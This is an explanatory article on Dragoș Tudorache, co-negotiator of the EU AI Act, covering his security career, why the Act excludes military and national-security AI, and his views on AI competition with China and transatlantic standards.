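# Dragoș Tudorache on military AI, competition with China and disinformation

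## What security experience did Dragoș Tudorache bring to AI policy?

Dragoș Tudorache (born 1975) is a Romanian lawyer and politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024. The Act sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. It imposes almost none on spam filters and many on software that helps police assess suspects, and it bans a few uses.

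Before he worked on AI law, Tudorache spent most of two decades in a Romanian court, in post-war Kosovo, in EU border policy and, for four months, at the head of Romania's interior ministry. His working experience of security was civilian. Police and border guards use some of the AI that the AI Act regulates most closely. The Act mostly doesn't apply to armies, because it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

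### From a court in Galați to the interior ministry

Tudorache became a judge at 22 in Galați, a city in eastern Romania, and gave up the post after three years. He told this story to a group of young people in an interview reproduced in Radu Burcă's *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism* (2026). He said the work fascinated him but limited what he could do. He went to Kosovo, which the United Nations was administering after NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. His security work there was legal rather than military. From 2000 to 2005, according to the career summary in the OECD's *Dragoș Tudorache*, he built and led legal departments for the UN and for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body. He remembers finding no administration or institutions, and learning how to choose people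 for new ones and write the rules around them.

He then worked on justice and anti-corruption at the European Commission's office in Bucharest while Romania prepared to join the EU, and afterwards became a Commission official. He managed projects including the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and the creation of eu-LISA, the agency that now runs both databases.

The Schengen Information System is a shared database of alerts. Police in one country enter a wanted person, a missing child, a stolen car or a foreigner they have barred from entry. An officer in another country who checks a passport or number plate sees the match and instructions on what to do. The Visa Information System holds applications for short-stay visas, with photographs and fingerprints. A consulate takes the fingerprints, and a border guard can later compare them with the traveller's to check that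 the visa belongs to that person. Software compares the prints, and when it errs, or when somebody has entered bad data, an innocent traveller may miss a flight or spend a night in a cell. Anyone who runs such a database has to decide who checks the data, who answers for a false match and how the traveller can complain. The AI Act raises much the same issues about AI. This parallel is an inference from Tudorache's career, and no statement in which he draws it has come to light.

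In 2015, when more than a million migrants and refugees reached Europe, Tudorache led the coordination and strategy unit of the Commission's department for migration and home affairs, as the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* also records. The department drafts EU law on asylum, borders and police cooperation but has no police force of its own.

Tudorache was Romania's interior minister from September 2016 to January 2017. He had joined the technocratic government of Dacian Cioloș late in 2015, first as head of the prime minister's office, and also served as minister for communications and the digital society. The interior ministry runs the national police, the gendarmerie, the border police and the emergency services, and it issues passports and keeps the population register. Its minister is therefore responsible for a great deal of personal data and for officers who can stop, search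 and arrest people. For an interior minister, AI is something to buy, such as face recognition that might find a suspect in a crowd or predictive software that might help a commander decide where to send patrols. People whom these tools wrongly single out have little say in whether the ministry buys them.

Tudorache later had to negotiate over these tools. In CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, the transcript of a 2022 interview at a Washington think tank, he describes the draft AI Act as a pyramid, with uses that "we should simply not have at all" at the top. In that category he discussed biometric technology in public spaces, with some exceptions for law enforcement, and predictive policing, which members of Parliament had added to the Commission's list. He expected an ideological fight over predictive policing and thought most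 political groups would want to keep the ban, but he did not give his own view. The final Act bans police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. It also bans predicting from profiling alone that somebody will commit a crime.

Tudorache cites one episode from counter-terrorism when explaining why AI needed a law. In the interview that Burcă reproduced, he said that during the rise of the Islamic State group, the EU asked social media platforms to sign up to a voluntary code on terrorist propaganda. All of them accepted. Ten years on, he said, they "were not doing enough", which is one reason he gives for wanting binding rules for AI instead of promises from companies. The episode informed his view of how to regulate AI. When he listed the risks that had started the debate, he began with biased recruitment software,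 then went on to banking, insurance and education.

### Two accounts of how the interest in AI began

Tudorache told CSIS that his interest in AI went back to an article he had read as interior minister. It described how AI would change societies, economies and, "very interestingly", government itself. States would have to become something like platforms, because citizens would expect public services in that form. He thought this would shape much of the political work ahead. He said the shifts in geopolitics and the growing importance of technology in relations between states came later. By the time he entered Parliament in 2019, he had made AI and the intersection of technology and geopolitics objectives.

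An April 2024 profile in MIT Technology Review traced Tudorache's interest in AI to an earlier date, 2015, and a different text, *Superintelligence*. That book, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about machines that far exceed human intelligence and the danger that people could not control them. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI* repeated the account the same month.

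The two versions can both be true. Tudorache was a Commission official for most of 2015 and did not take over the interior ministry until September 2016, so the book could have come first and the article a year or so later. But they suggest different concerns, since the article was about a state that uses AI to serve its citizens and the book was about a technology that might escape everybody's control. In 2026 he gave another date, saying he entered the AI debate in 2019, and connected the origins of regulation with discrimination. None of these accounts starts with weapons or with anything he saw in police work. The 2022 version is somewhat better evidence of how he saw his own path because it is recorded in his own words, but people tidy up such stories, and he was speaking to an American audience about a law on civilian uses.

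### What the posts in Parliament could decide

Tudorache's first major AI post was chair of AIDA, Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. He told CSIS that he "very much pushed for" its creation. Parliament set it up in 2020 to study the effects of AI across the economy, including defence, compare how other countries were handling it, and propose a common European approach. As a special committee, AIDA was temporary and could not make law. It held hearings for 18 months and adopted its recommendations in March 2022, warning that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological leadership. The German conservative Axel Voss drafted the report and the members amended it, so its text is not Tudorache's own statement.

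The hearings did cover defence. In March 2021 NATO's deputy secretary general, the Romanian diplomat Mircea Geoană, spoke to AIDA and a second committee about what NATO (2021) called the external policy dimension of AI. In *Opening remarks*, Geoană (2021) thanked Tudorache in Romanian as chair and argued that new technologies were changing how countries wage and win wars.

Tudorache held several other seats that touched on security, and their powers differed a good deal.

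| Post | What it allowed | What it did not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of AIDA | Run hearings and steer a study of AI | Propose or amend a law |
| AI Act rapporteur for the civil liberties committee | Draft Parliament's position with Benifei and negotiate it | Settle the text without a majority in Parliament and the agreement of the governments |
| Member, foreign affairs committee | Question EU officials and vote on reports | Set foreign policy, which the governments control |
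| Member, subcommittee on security and defence | Hear witnesses and prepare defence reports for the foreign affairs committee | Decide on forces or weapons |
| Member, delegation for relations with the United States | Meet members of Congress | Negotiate agreements for the EU |
| Member, Pegasus inquiry | Investigate the use of spyware and recommend changes | Compel governments to testify, or punish anyone |

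Tudorache, a former interior minister, sat on the committee that investigated how European governments and their security services had used Pegasus and similar spyware, including against journalists and politicians. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone.

Tudorache helped write binding rules on AI only as rapporteur, a role that came from the civil liberties committee. He could question generals and ministers about military AI in the subcommittee that dealt with armed forces, but that subcommittee wrote no laws. The one law he was drafting mainly covered non-military matters. Friends of Europe's *How democracy ends (and begins again)* quotes him looking back on a negotiation that covered subjects from agriculture to space.

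Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Council and Parliament then work on the proposal separately. In the Council, which represents the member states' governments, diplomats seek a common position under the country that holds the rotating presidency. In Parliament, a rapporteur (for the AI Act, Tudorache and Benifei together) drafts changes and bargains with the political groups until a majority supports them, first in committee and then in the full chamber. Tudorache told CSIS that Parliament can rewrite the text as it sees fit if it has that majority. The rapporteurs then represent Parliament in closed negotiations with the Council, known as trilogues, with the Commission present. They keep going back to their groups, because both Parliament and the Council must approve the result. In 2022, Tudorache hoped to begin trilogues the following January and finish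 by the end of 2023. Parliament did not agree its position until June 2023, but the negotiators reached a deal that December.

### Conferences on AI and defence

Tudorache could choose his own subjects outside committee work, and on 30 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he hosted a three-hour conference in Brussels called "AI and the Future of Europe". He hosted it for Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, of which he was a vice-president. The conference had two themes, AI in European security and defence, and AI in democracy and elections. According to an announcement that the Boston Global Forum (2022) published three days before the event, the organisers expected the Union's resilience to be tested in 2024, when Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament.

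The confirmed speakers included Geoană and Torsten Reil, the founder of Helsing, a German company that makes AI software for armed forces. Another was Yll Bajraktari, who had run the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Washington on AI and defence. The list also included Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola; European Commission vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Věra Jourová; and Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who studies AI at KU Leuven.

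The programme was unusual for someone negotiating a law that excludes military AI. Tudorache evidently thought that AI's role in defence and elections should be discussed together, and that a weapons software company should take part. His arguments there can't be inferred from the guest list, and although the organisers planned a livestream on LinkedIn, no recording or transcript of his remarks seems to be publicly available.

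In spring 2024 he hosted a larger conference on AI, defence and geopolitics, which nearly 400 people attended, according to MIT Technology Review. His speech there also does not appear to be on record. That June he was on the programme of a trade fair in Málaga, for a 40-minute panel that DES's *The new defense challenge in the exponential era* (2024) advertised as covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and external and internal threats. By the end of his term, organisers were inviting him to speak on defence itself. These events are good evidence that he was interested in military AI, but they show very little about his opinions on it.

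### Adviser in the Commission since 2024

Tudorache's term in Parliament ended in July 2024, although some reference pages still list him as a sitting member. Later that year he joined the private office of Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy. The two knew each other well because Séjourné had chaired the Renew Europe group while Tudorache was one of its vice-presidents.

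In the interview from May 2026 that Burcă reproduced, the young people still addressed Tudorache as a diplomatic adviser at the Commission. The European Commission gives his title as "Diplomatic Advisor, Economic Security and Tech Sovereignty". His duties include relations with the United States and China, the screening of foreign investment, and diplomacy over critical raw materials. He also follows other commissioners' work on AI, chips, quantum technology, cybersecurity, space and defence. As an adviser, he prepares positions and talks to foreign governments, but unlike Séjourné, he does not vote on the Commission's decisions.

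## Why does the AI Act exclude military AI, and where did Tudorache stand?

The Commission, not Tudorache, decided to exclude military AI from the AI Act, and it did so before Parliament saw a draft. On 4 March 2021, seven weeks before the Commission published its proposal, its director for defence industry, François Arbault, spoke at a hearing of AIDA, the committee Tudorache chaired. According to the European Parliament's *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (2021), a working paper on the hearing, Arbault explained that the law would not cover military uses because its legal basis did not allow it.

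The AI Act leaves out military AI because neither of the two treaty articles that give the EU power to pass it covers how a government fights. One lets the EU harmonise national rules so that products can circulate freely in the single market, and the other concerns personal data. The limits of this legal basis don't explain why the final exclusion also covers intelligence services, which national governments added.

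### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022), a civil society group that wanted a narrow exclusion. The proposed article did not mention national security.

Diplomats in the Council added it within months. In a compromise text of November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) presented the addition as a clarification and cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. By late 2022 the Council's position also covered defence. It reflected the will of a number of member states, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. ECNL pointed out that the EU treaties use "defence"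 and "military" separately, which suggests that the two words can mean different things. Adding "defence" could therefore widen the exclusion.

Parliament instead kept the Commission's military-only wording in the position it adopted in June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The negotiators then had to combine the versions in the trilogues.

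| Version | What falls outside the Act | Must the purpose be exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Military systems | Yes |
| Council, late 2022 | Military, defence and national security activities, whoever carries them out | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Military systems | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | Systems for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the activity | Yes |

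The governments won most of this. They got national security and defence excluded in Article 2(3), along with the phrase "regardless of the type of entity", which puts a private contractor working for an intelligence service outside the Act too. Parliament's side kept the word "exclusively". In the final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act does not apply to systems "where and in so far" as somebody sells or uses them "exclusively" for the listed purposes, so a system that also has a civilian purpose can't escape the Act entirely.

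### The reasons in recital 24

EU laws open with numbered recitals, in which the legislators explain their reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 24 of the AI Act, as printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, gives separate reasons for excluding military and national security uses.

The legislators again cited Article 4(2) to justify excluding military and defence uses. They added that defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty and is subject to public international law, which they considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in war. For national security, they cited the member states' sole responsibility for it, the operational needs of the security services and the national rules that already apply to those services.

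The argument about the EU's powers is strong for military operations but weaker for products. The EU has already used its single-market powers to regulate how governments buy defence equipment, so it might have found a way to require, say, accuracy tests from companies that sell AI to armies. The argument from international law has a different weakness. The legislators left military AI to that law, whose general rules of war apply to AI as they do to artillery. But Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, notes that no binding EU or international law deals specifically with AI in armed conflict.

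### One drone, three uses

If a company builds image-recognition software that helps an army drone pick out people and vehicles on the ground, and only the army will use it, the AI Act imposes no obligations on the company or the army. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, as the law firm CMS stresses, so it applies even though the company is a private business.

A year later the army lends the drone to the border police, who want to find people crossing a forest at night. Border control is not a military purpose, so the Act now applies, even if the loan lasts a week. Under recital 24, whoever uses a military system for another purpose must make sure that it complies, in this case the border police. Software that detects people for border control generally counts as high-risk, so somebody has to document how it works, test its accuracy, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The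 police did not build the software and may have no access to the data the company trained it on. The company sold only to the army and has no duties under the Act.

The company then offers the software to armies and border police. This makes it a provider under the Act, so it has to meet the high-risk requirements itself. The border police still have duties as users, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system. An army can buy the same product and use it in combat without following the Act.

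The legal scholar Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, expects suppliers in this position to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. The Act doesn't require this, and they could sell one compliant product to both customers. A second version would be worth developing only if compliance made the military product slower, more expensive or less useful.

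Civilian software can also be put to military use, and that use falls outside the Act. This would apply if an army took a commercial program for counting cattle from the air and used it on soldiers. Such transfers are increasingly important. At the March 2021 hearing, NATO's Geoană told AIDA that new defence technology was often dual-use and that private civilian firms largely drove it, unlike in many earlier periods.

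In this example, the interior ministry could argue that the Act did not apply to the night patrols in the forest if it described them as national security instead of border control.

### What Tudorache said about defence

There is no known first-hand statement by Tudorache on the military exclusion or on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. One may well exist, because Parltrack's *67 Plenary speeches of Dragoş TUDORACHE* covers only the full chamber, and he also sat in the defence subcommittee and gave many interviews. If he was silent, the reason may be that all the institutions agreed from the start that the Act should not cover purely military systems, so a rapporteur had little to negotiate on that point.

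The closest remark is from the March 2021 hearing, where Tudorache, summing up, called interoperability with NATO and Europe's other allies "of crucial importance" for both defence and cybersecurity, according to European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI*. Interoperability means that allied forces can connect their systems and share data. He thought it would make Europe more resilient and its citizens safer. Parliament's working paper prints nearly the same statement, but omits the sentence about NATO and keeps his broader call for a digital partnership with the United States. He did not propose rules for military AI in either version.

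He had heard proposals for such rules at that hearing. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, called for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and oblige states to keep meaningful human control over the rest. Anja Dahlmann, who led an international panel on the subject, preferred a mix of binding law and softer commitments that could change with the technology. She said that, at a minimum, an operator must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Pieter Elands of TNO, a Dutch research institute, warned that states could not fully prohibit weapons that lacked meaningful human control without an agreed definition of the term.

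Parliament had a clear position on military AI, and it deserves the credit for that position rather than Tudorache. In 2018 it called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2021 it adopted a resolution on military AI by the French member Gilles Lebreton, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, as reported in Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. In the resolution, Parliament asked for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that AI could not replace human decisions. Parltrack lists no speech by Tudorache on the resolution. His two plenary speeches on the day of the vote were about the new American president and appointments to the European prosecutor's office.

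Axel Voss drafted AIDA's own resolution, which Parliament adopted in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). None of these resolutions bound the governments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) still describes Parliament's view in much the same terms, saying that AI matters strategically for defence, that the EU should regulate it, and that lethal autonomous weapons should be illegal.

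Tudorache was more outspoken on defence in general. In September 2023 he spoke for Renew Europe about EDIRPA, a 300-million-euro scheme to encourage governments to buy weapons together. One of its rapporteurs, Zdzisław Krasnodębski, pointed out that the treaties allowed the EU to spend the money only on helping states to cooperate, not on the weapons themselves. Tudorache called the budget modest but saw the scheme as preparation for "a true defence union". He expected "reflexes of sovereignty" in national administrations and said that governments had to overcome them. His speech appears in English in the Bulgarian edition of the debate record, the European Parliament's *Акт за укрепване на европейската отбранителна промишленост чрез съвместни обществени поръчки* (2023).

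The military exclusion protects the same sovereignty that Tudorache was asking defence ministries to relax. But he was talking about joint purchasing, and a politician can want European armies to buy the same equipment without wanting the EU to regulate military AI. His address to the IIEA, an Irish institute for international affairs, does not show whether he wanted such regulation either. Its published summary, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mentions AI's effect on geopolitics but not weapons.

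### The dispute over police and national security

Tudorache did take a position on civilian security. In the plenary debate on the AI Act in June 2023, he rejected mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing, "full stop" (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). He also wanted every authority that enforces the law to be under strict democratic oversight. A year earlier in Washington, he had only predicted that there would be an argument about predictive policing.

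That October, on the eve of a negotiating round, Tudorache gave Fleming-Jones an interview for the Euronews article *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*. The first obstacle he named was a group of exemptions that the Council wanted. One was for national security. Others would let police use face recognition in public places, but Parliament wanted "a hard ban" on this. The Council also wanted police to have more freedom to use some high-risk systems. Tudorache thought these demands were connected and that the negotiators could settle them together.

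He acknowledged that his own side was in a weak position. The European People's Party, the main centre-right group, and others had thought Parliament's prohibition went too far, and he needed a compromise that could still pass the chamber. He said none of the institutions could negotiate from "red line positions". He therefore described the national security exemption as something the Council wanted, without calling it unacceptable. In December the Council obtained it, along with exceptions to the ban on real-time face recognition. The interview shows that Tudorache expected to make a trade, but not what he thought of this one.

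### Objections to the exclusion

In March 2022, the civil society group ECNL published proposals to narrow the exclusion. *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (ECNL, 2022) lists European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others as supporters. The groups feared that governments would label intrusive surveillance as "national security". Vogiatzoglou shares some of this concern, especially about border management, because member states have no common definition of national security.

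In a 2020 case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary public security deals with the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. The two differ in how serious and specific the threat is. A judge might be able to apply that test after the event, but a company can't apply it before selling a product, because nobody knows yet which threats the customer will face.

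Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent, in which governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. Tudorache sat on the parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus, but no remark by him making the same comparison has been found.

She also gives the best answer to this fear. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI alone, so they buy from industry and share systems with the police. A shared system no longer serves national security exclusively, so the Act applies. A company that built a separate product to avoid the Act might not recover the cost, since the Act already gives police several exceptions. This argument is more reassuring about products on the open market than about a large intelligence service with its own engineers. National authorities will also do much of the interpreting until somebody brings a case.

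Vogiatzoglou objects on legal grounds to the phrase "regardless of the type of entity". In the 2020 ruling, the Court held that the national security exception covered only the state's own activity. EU law applies when a state obliges a private company to help, for instance by requiring a telecoms operator to retain customers' data. The AI Act does not make this distinction, so in her view it arguably conflicts with the Court's reading of the treaties, which ranks above any regulation. Member states had tried nearly the same wording in 2021, in a proposed law on the privacy of communications.

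A reasonable reply is that the Court was deciding when a government may use national security to escape an EU law that would otherwise apply to it. It did not say that the EU must regulate everything it has the power to regulate, and legislators may write a law with a narrow scope. Even if that is right, the ruling limits what agencies can do. If an intelligence service takes location records from a phone company and uses AI to flag suspects in them, the AI Act may not apply, but EU data protection law does, because the data came from a private firm. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies, since it has no general exclusion for national security.

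Other critics worry more about systems that move between military and civilian use. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the Lithuanian political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that the exclusion leaves military AI "largely outside regulation" while the line between the two uses blurs. One example of this trend is NATO's 2025 purchase of Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets.

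NATO is not an EU body and targeting is plainly military, so even the Commission's narrow 2021 wording would have excluded Maven. A drone that the army lends to the border police is a better example for the critics. The Act covers the drone as soon as the police switch it on, but a regulator can enforce the Act only if it learns of the loan, which the Act doesn't require the army to report.

### Which rules do apply to military AI

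International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever technology an army uses. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Many states must also review a new weapon's legality before they use it. CMS advises doing this review for AI that affects targeting before deployment and again whenever its functions change materially, which could happen often with software. Export controls can restrict the transfer of models, training data and know-how.

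The EU has some influence through the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and whose rules exclude certain autonomous weapons. Minor (2021) described this exclusion to the AIDA hearing in *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons*, when the rules were still in draft. The exclusion doesn't bind a government that pays for a weapon by itself.

Some campaigners want common European rules as well. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* argues that separate national laws won't be effective because defence policies are interconnected. It asks for minimum safeguards, including a mandatory assessment of the effect on human rights. The governments that kept military AI out of the AI Act would have to agree to these rules.

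Talks have moved a little further at the United Nations, where countries negotiating on conventional weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. The principles confirm that humanitarian law applies to such weapons, but they are not themselves binding. A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible international instrument. Governments still disagree about whether it should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Even a treaty would bind only the states that join it.

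## How does Tudorache see AI in the competition with China?

Tudorache sees the competition with China largely as a contest over whose AI rules the rest of the world will follow. He also wants Europe to catch up in money and talent, but when he talks about China itself, he talks mostly about surveillance and standards. He made this argument most fully in the 2022 interview with CSIS, without naming China.

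### From values to standards

A government can use AI to help people, for instance by predicting where a city will need ambulances, or to watch and rank them. Tudorache told CSIS that "other models" use AI "to control society" and put citizens in "different boxes according to the interests of the government". He thought competition with these models gave Europeans a reason to direct the technology's development themselves.

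Democracies would have to agree on values first, and he believed the EU and the United States already did. They could then agree on technical standards, the specifications that engineers follow, such as how to measure the error rate of a face recognition system. Laws fall between values and standards, and he did not expect them to converge, because Europeans and Americans have different traditions of writing them. With shared standards, a company in Ohio and one in Bavaria could still build and test their products the same way under different laws.

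Tudorache wanted to extend this work to Japan, Australia, India and South Korea, which he counted among Europe's "like-minded partners", to create a model for AI rules that suited all democracies. The AIDA committee's *Working Paper on AI and the Future of Democracy* records that he called at a hearing for an "alliance of digital democracies" to set rules and red lines worldwide. He added that Europe first had to make sure it did not allow mass surveillance or social scoring by the state.

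Turning values into standards is the hardest step. Two democracies can agree that AI should respect privacy and still disagree about whether a police camera may match faces against a database. Tudorache argued with EU governments about this in 2023.

### Where he names China

Tudorache was more direct in earlier interviews. In Science|Business' *Europe too ‘defeatist’ on artificial intelligence* (2020), he said parts of the Chinese model were incompatible with Europe's belief in individual rights, and he did not expect the two sides to agree soon.

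He also discussed autonomous weapons in that interview, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. "No decisions should be taken solely by a machine without any human control," he said. He did not say whether the EU should ban such weapons, and he did not connect them with China.

In May 2021, Tudorache said in Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* that China used AI to "social score and survey every second of their people's lives". This is an exaggeration, because China's social credit system has mostly consisted of separate blacklists and local schemes, many of them for businesses, rather than one AI-generated score for every citizen. But the Chinese state does use AI for surveillance on a large scale, so the contrast he was drawing still holds.

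In TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for “human-centred” AI*, also from 2021, Tudorache accepted that outsiders have very little influence over what China does within its borders, and his aim was fairly limited: "Chinese views on the use of AI must not become the international standard". The article also contains the phrase "halt the rise of China", but that is the writer's wording, not a quotation from him.

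Tudorache was most careful on 5 October 2021, when Parliament debated relations with the United States. He spoke as shadow rapporteur for Renew Europe, meaning that he negotiated the report for that political group. He said Europe could be "a powerful ally" to the Americans in their contest with China, but did not take sides "out of inertia or reflex". He also said that trusted allies consult one another before strategic decisions. Other speakers complained about AUKUS, the defence pact that the United States, Britain and Australia had announced three weeks earlier without consulting the EU. His speech is in the European Parliament's *Prihodnost odnosov med EU in ZDA* (2021), the Slovenian edition of the record.

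He also criticised Europe for acting slowly and speaking with "27 different voices". He wanted governments to decide foreign policy by qualified majority, so that no single government could block a common position. In the resolution, members backed a coordinated stance with Washington on Russia and China, according to the European Parliament.

On other occasions he did not name China. The IIEA's summary of his address mentions only "authoritarian regimes", and in Parliament in May 2022 he referred to "other players on the global stage". Both descriptions fit China but also other countries.

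### The Trade and Technology Council

Tudorache's main instrument was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for ministers and senior officials that first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. The TTC could not make law, but its working groups compared plans on issues such as AI standards, supply chains and foreign investment screening.

Tudorache welcomed the first meeting in a statement published by IEU Monitoring. He wanted the EU and the United States to speak with one voice on digital standards and to protect their supply chains from "non-democracies and non-market economies". He listed "coercion through technological dependence" among the dangers. He also asked for joint public funding of ambitious technology projects and for structured work between the European Parliament and Congress. Involving the legislatures made sense because only they could put into law any principles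 that officials agreed on in Pittsburgh.

The TTC produced a joint AI road map in December 2022, which began to set out common work on standards. A 2023 essay published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, rated the TTC's results on AI as modest. A quarrel over American subsidies for electric cars had overshadowed the December meeting, even though the EU and the United States had the same view of China.

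### A different Brussels effect

EU rules often spread to other countries, which is known as the Brussels effect. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A foreign company that handles Europeans' data has to comply, and may find it cheaper to apply one policy everywhere. Other governments then copy parts of the law.

In May 2021 Tudorache expected the AI Act to set a global standard, as the GDPR had. He told Science|Business that even China could not ignore it, because Chinese companies that wanted to sell abroad would have to take account of it. He was more cautious with TU Delft, predicting only that the law would influence other countries.

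In 2022 Tudorache told CSIS that Europeans had to look at the Brussels effect "differently". If the EU wanted its law to inspire others, he said, it should keep the draft close to what its partners already accepted.

He applied this first to the definition of AI. Critics said the Commission's original definition was so broad that it covered almost all software. Tudorache preferred one close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, because many countries already accepted it. Otherwise a program for assessing loans might count as AI in Frankfurt and as ordinary software in New York, making it hard for the EU and the US to agree on how to test it. The final Act closely follows the OECD's definition.

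Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supports his caution. She expects parts of the Act to influence global markets, but doubts that Europe can set a comprehensive international standard alone. However, the more the EU converges on rules its partners already accept, the less it can export the ones they don't, such as its limits on predictive policing.

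### Parliament's warning in 2022

AIDA's final report gave a stronger warning than most of Tudorache's own statements. Parliament concluded that undemocratic states might set the global standards for AI because the EU had fallen behind. Members objected to authoritarian governments that rank their citizens, but also to dominant technology platforms that profile their users, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*.

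When the full chamber debated the report, Tudorache called AI "a geopolitical issue" and asked for closer cooperation with democratic partners, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim Report of Proceedings of 3 May 2022* (2024). The report's drafter, Axel Voss, argued that Europe could set global standards only if it was also a world leader in the technology. Otherwise, he said, it would become "a kind of digital colony" of powers that did not share its values. In the same debate, the Commission's Margrethe Vestager put public and private investment in AI across Europe at about 14 billion euros a year, against a goal of 20 billion.

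Pernando Barrena Arza, speaking for The Left, objected to what he called a "pro-United States and anti-China approach" throughout the report. His group wanted the EU to work through the United Nations, but the committee refused. His argument is reasonable where rules need China's consent to work, as they do for autonomous weapons. It is less convincing for state surveillance, because governments that practise it are unlikely to vote for a standard that forbids it.

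### Does the AI Act weaken democracies?

The AI Act's critics also start from Voss's belief that influence depends on technological strength. In the essay that CEPA published in 2023, which gives its author's opinion and not the think tank's, the author argues on national security grounds that heavy compliance duties slow European companies down, while autocracies face few similar restraints. Democracies then fall behind, and whoever builds the leading systems decides which values go into them. The author saw the danger in Chinese products and did not expect a "Beijing effect" in which other countries copy Chinese AI law.

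One example was TikTok, whose privacy policy let employees in China see European users' data by methods the company described as compatible with the GDPR. This seems to count against Tudorache's prediction that EU rules would change how Chinese companies behave. But in 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros over transfers of data to China, a decision TikTok appealed. The rules had more force than the essay suggested, although enforcing them took years.

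The author was not against all regulation and called the American approach "dangerous laissez-faire", but complained that some of the Act's requirements might be impossible to meet. Nobody could fully explain the output of a large neural network, for example, and small companies would struggle most with the paperwork.

Tudorache spoke to CSIS the year before the essay appeared, but he had already heard the same complaint many times. He said that "80 to 90 percent of all AI" would not be regulated, because it did not affect people's rights or interests. When his interviewer mentioned software that checks industrial parts for rust, he said he was fighting for a filter in the text to exempt such industrial AI.

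He also defended self-assessment, which lets a company check its own compliance instead of paying an outside body to certify it. Other members of Parliament wanted outside checks as a stronger guarantee. The final Act keeps self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

The third part of his answer was the regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. A start-up with software for assessing borrowers could find out whether the high-risk rules applied and what it had to change. Regulators would see where the rules didn't work and could adjust them. Tudorache wanted sandboxes at national, regional and city level, so that a young engineer could use one as easily as a company with "a whole army of lawyers". The Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox.

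His estimate of 80 to 90 percent has held up reasonably well. High-risk systems made up 18 percent of the AI that businesses used in 2023, according to GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025), a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. However, that figure doesn't measure the systems' share of economic value. In 2022 Tudorache also said that somebody who only produced code that had not yet been given a purpose would be "regulation free". But the final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which are the most important products in the competition with China.

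The timing weakens the critics' strongest claim. In the 2020 interview, before there was a draft Act, Tudorache said Europe was behind in AI investment "by quite a sizeable margin" and was losing its mathematicians to the United States. The Act can't have caused that gap, though it could widen it. Democracies as a group were not behind China. Csernatoni reports that private AI investment in 2022 was 47.4 billion dollars in the United States and 13.4 billion in China. An EU law would weaken the whole group only if it also slowed American companies, or if Europe would otherwise have contributed a great deal, so the charge is more plausible about Europe than about democracies in general.

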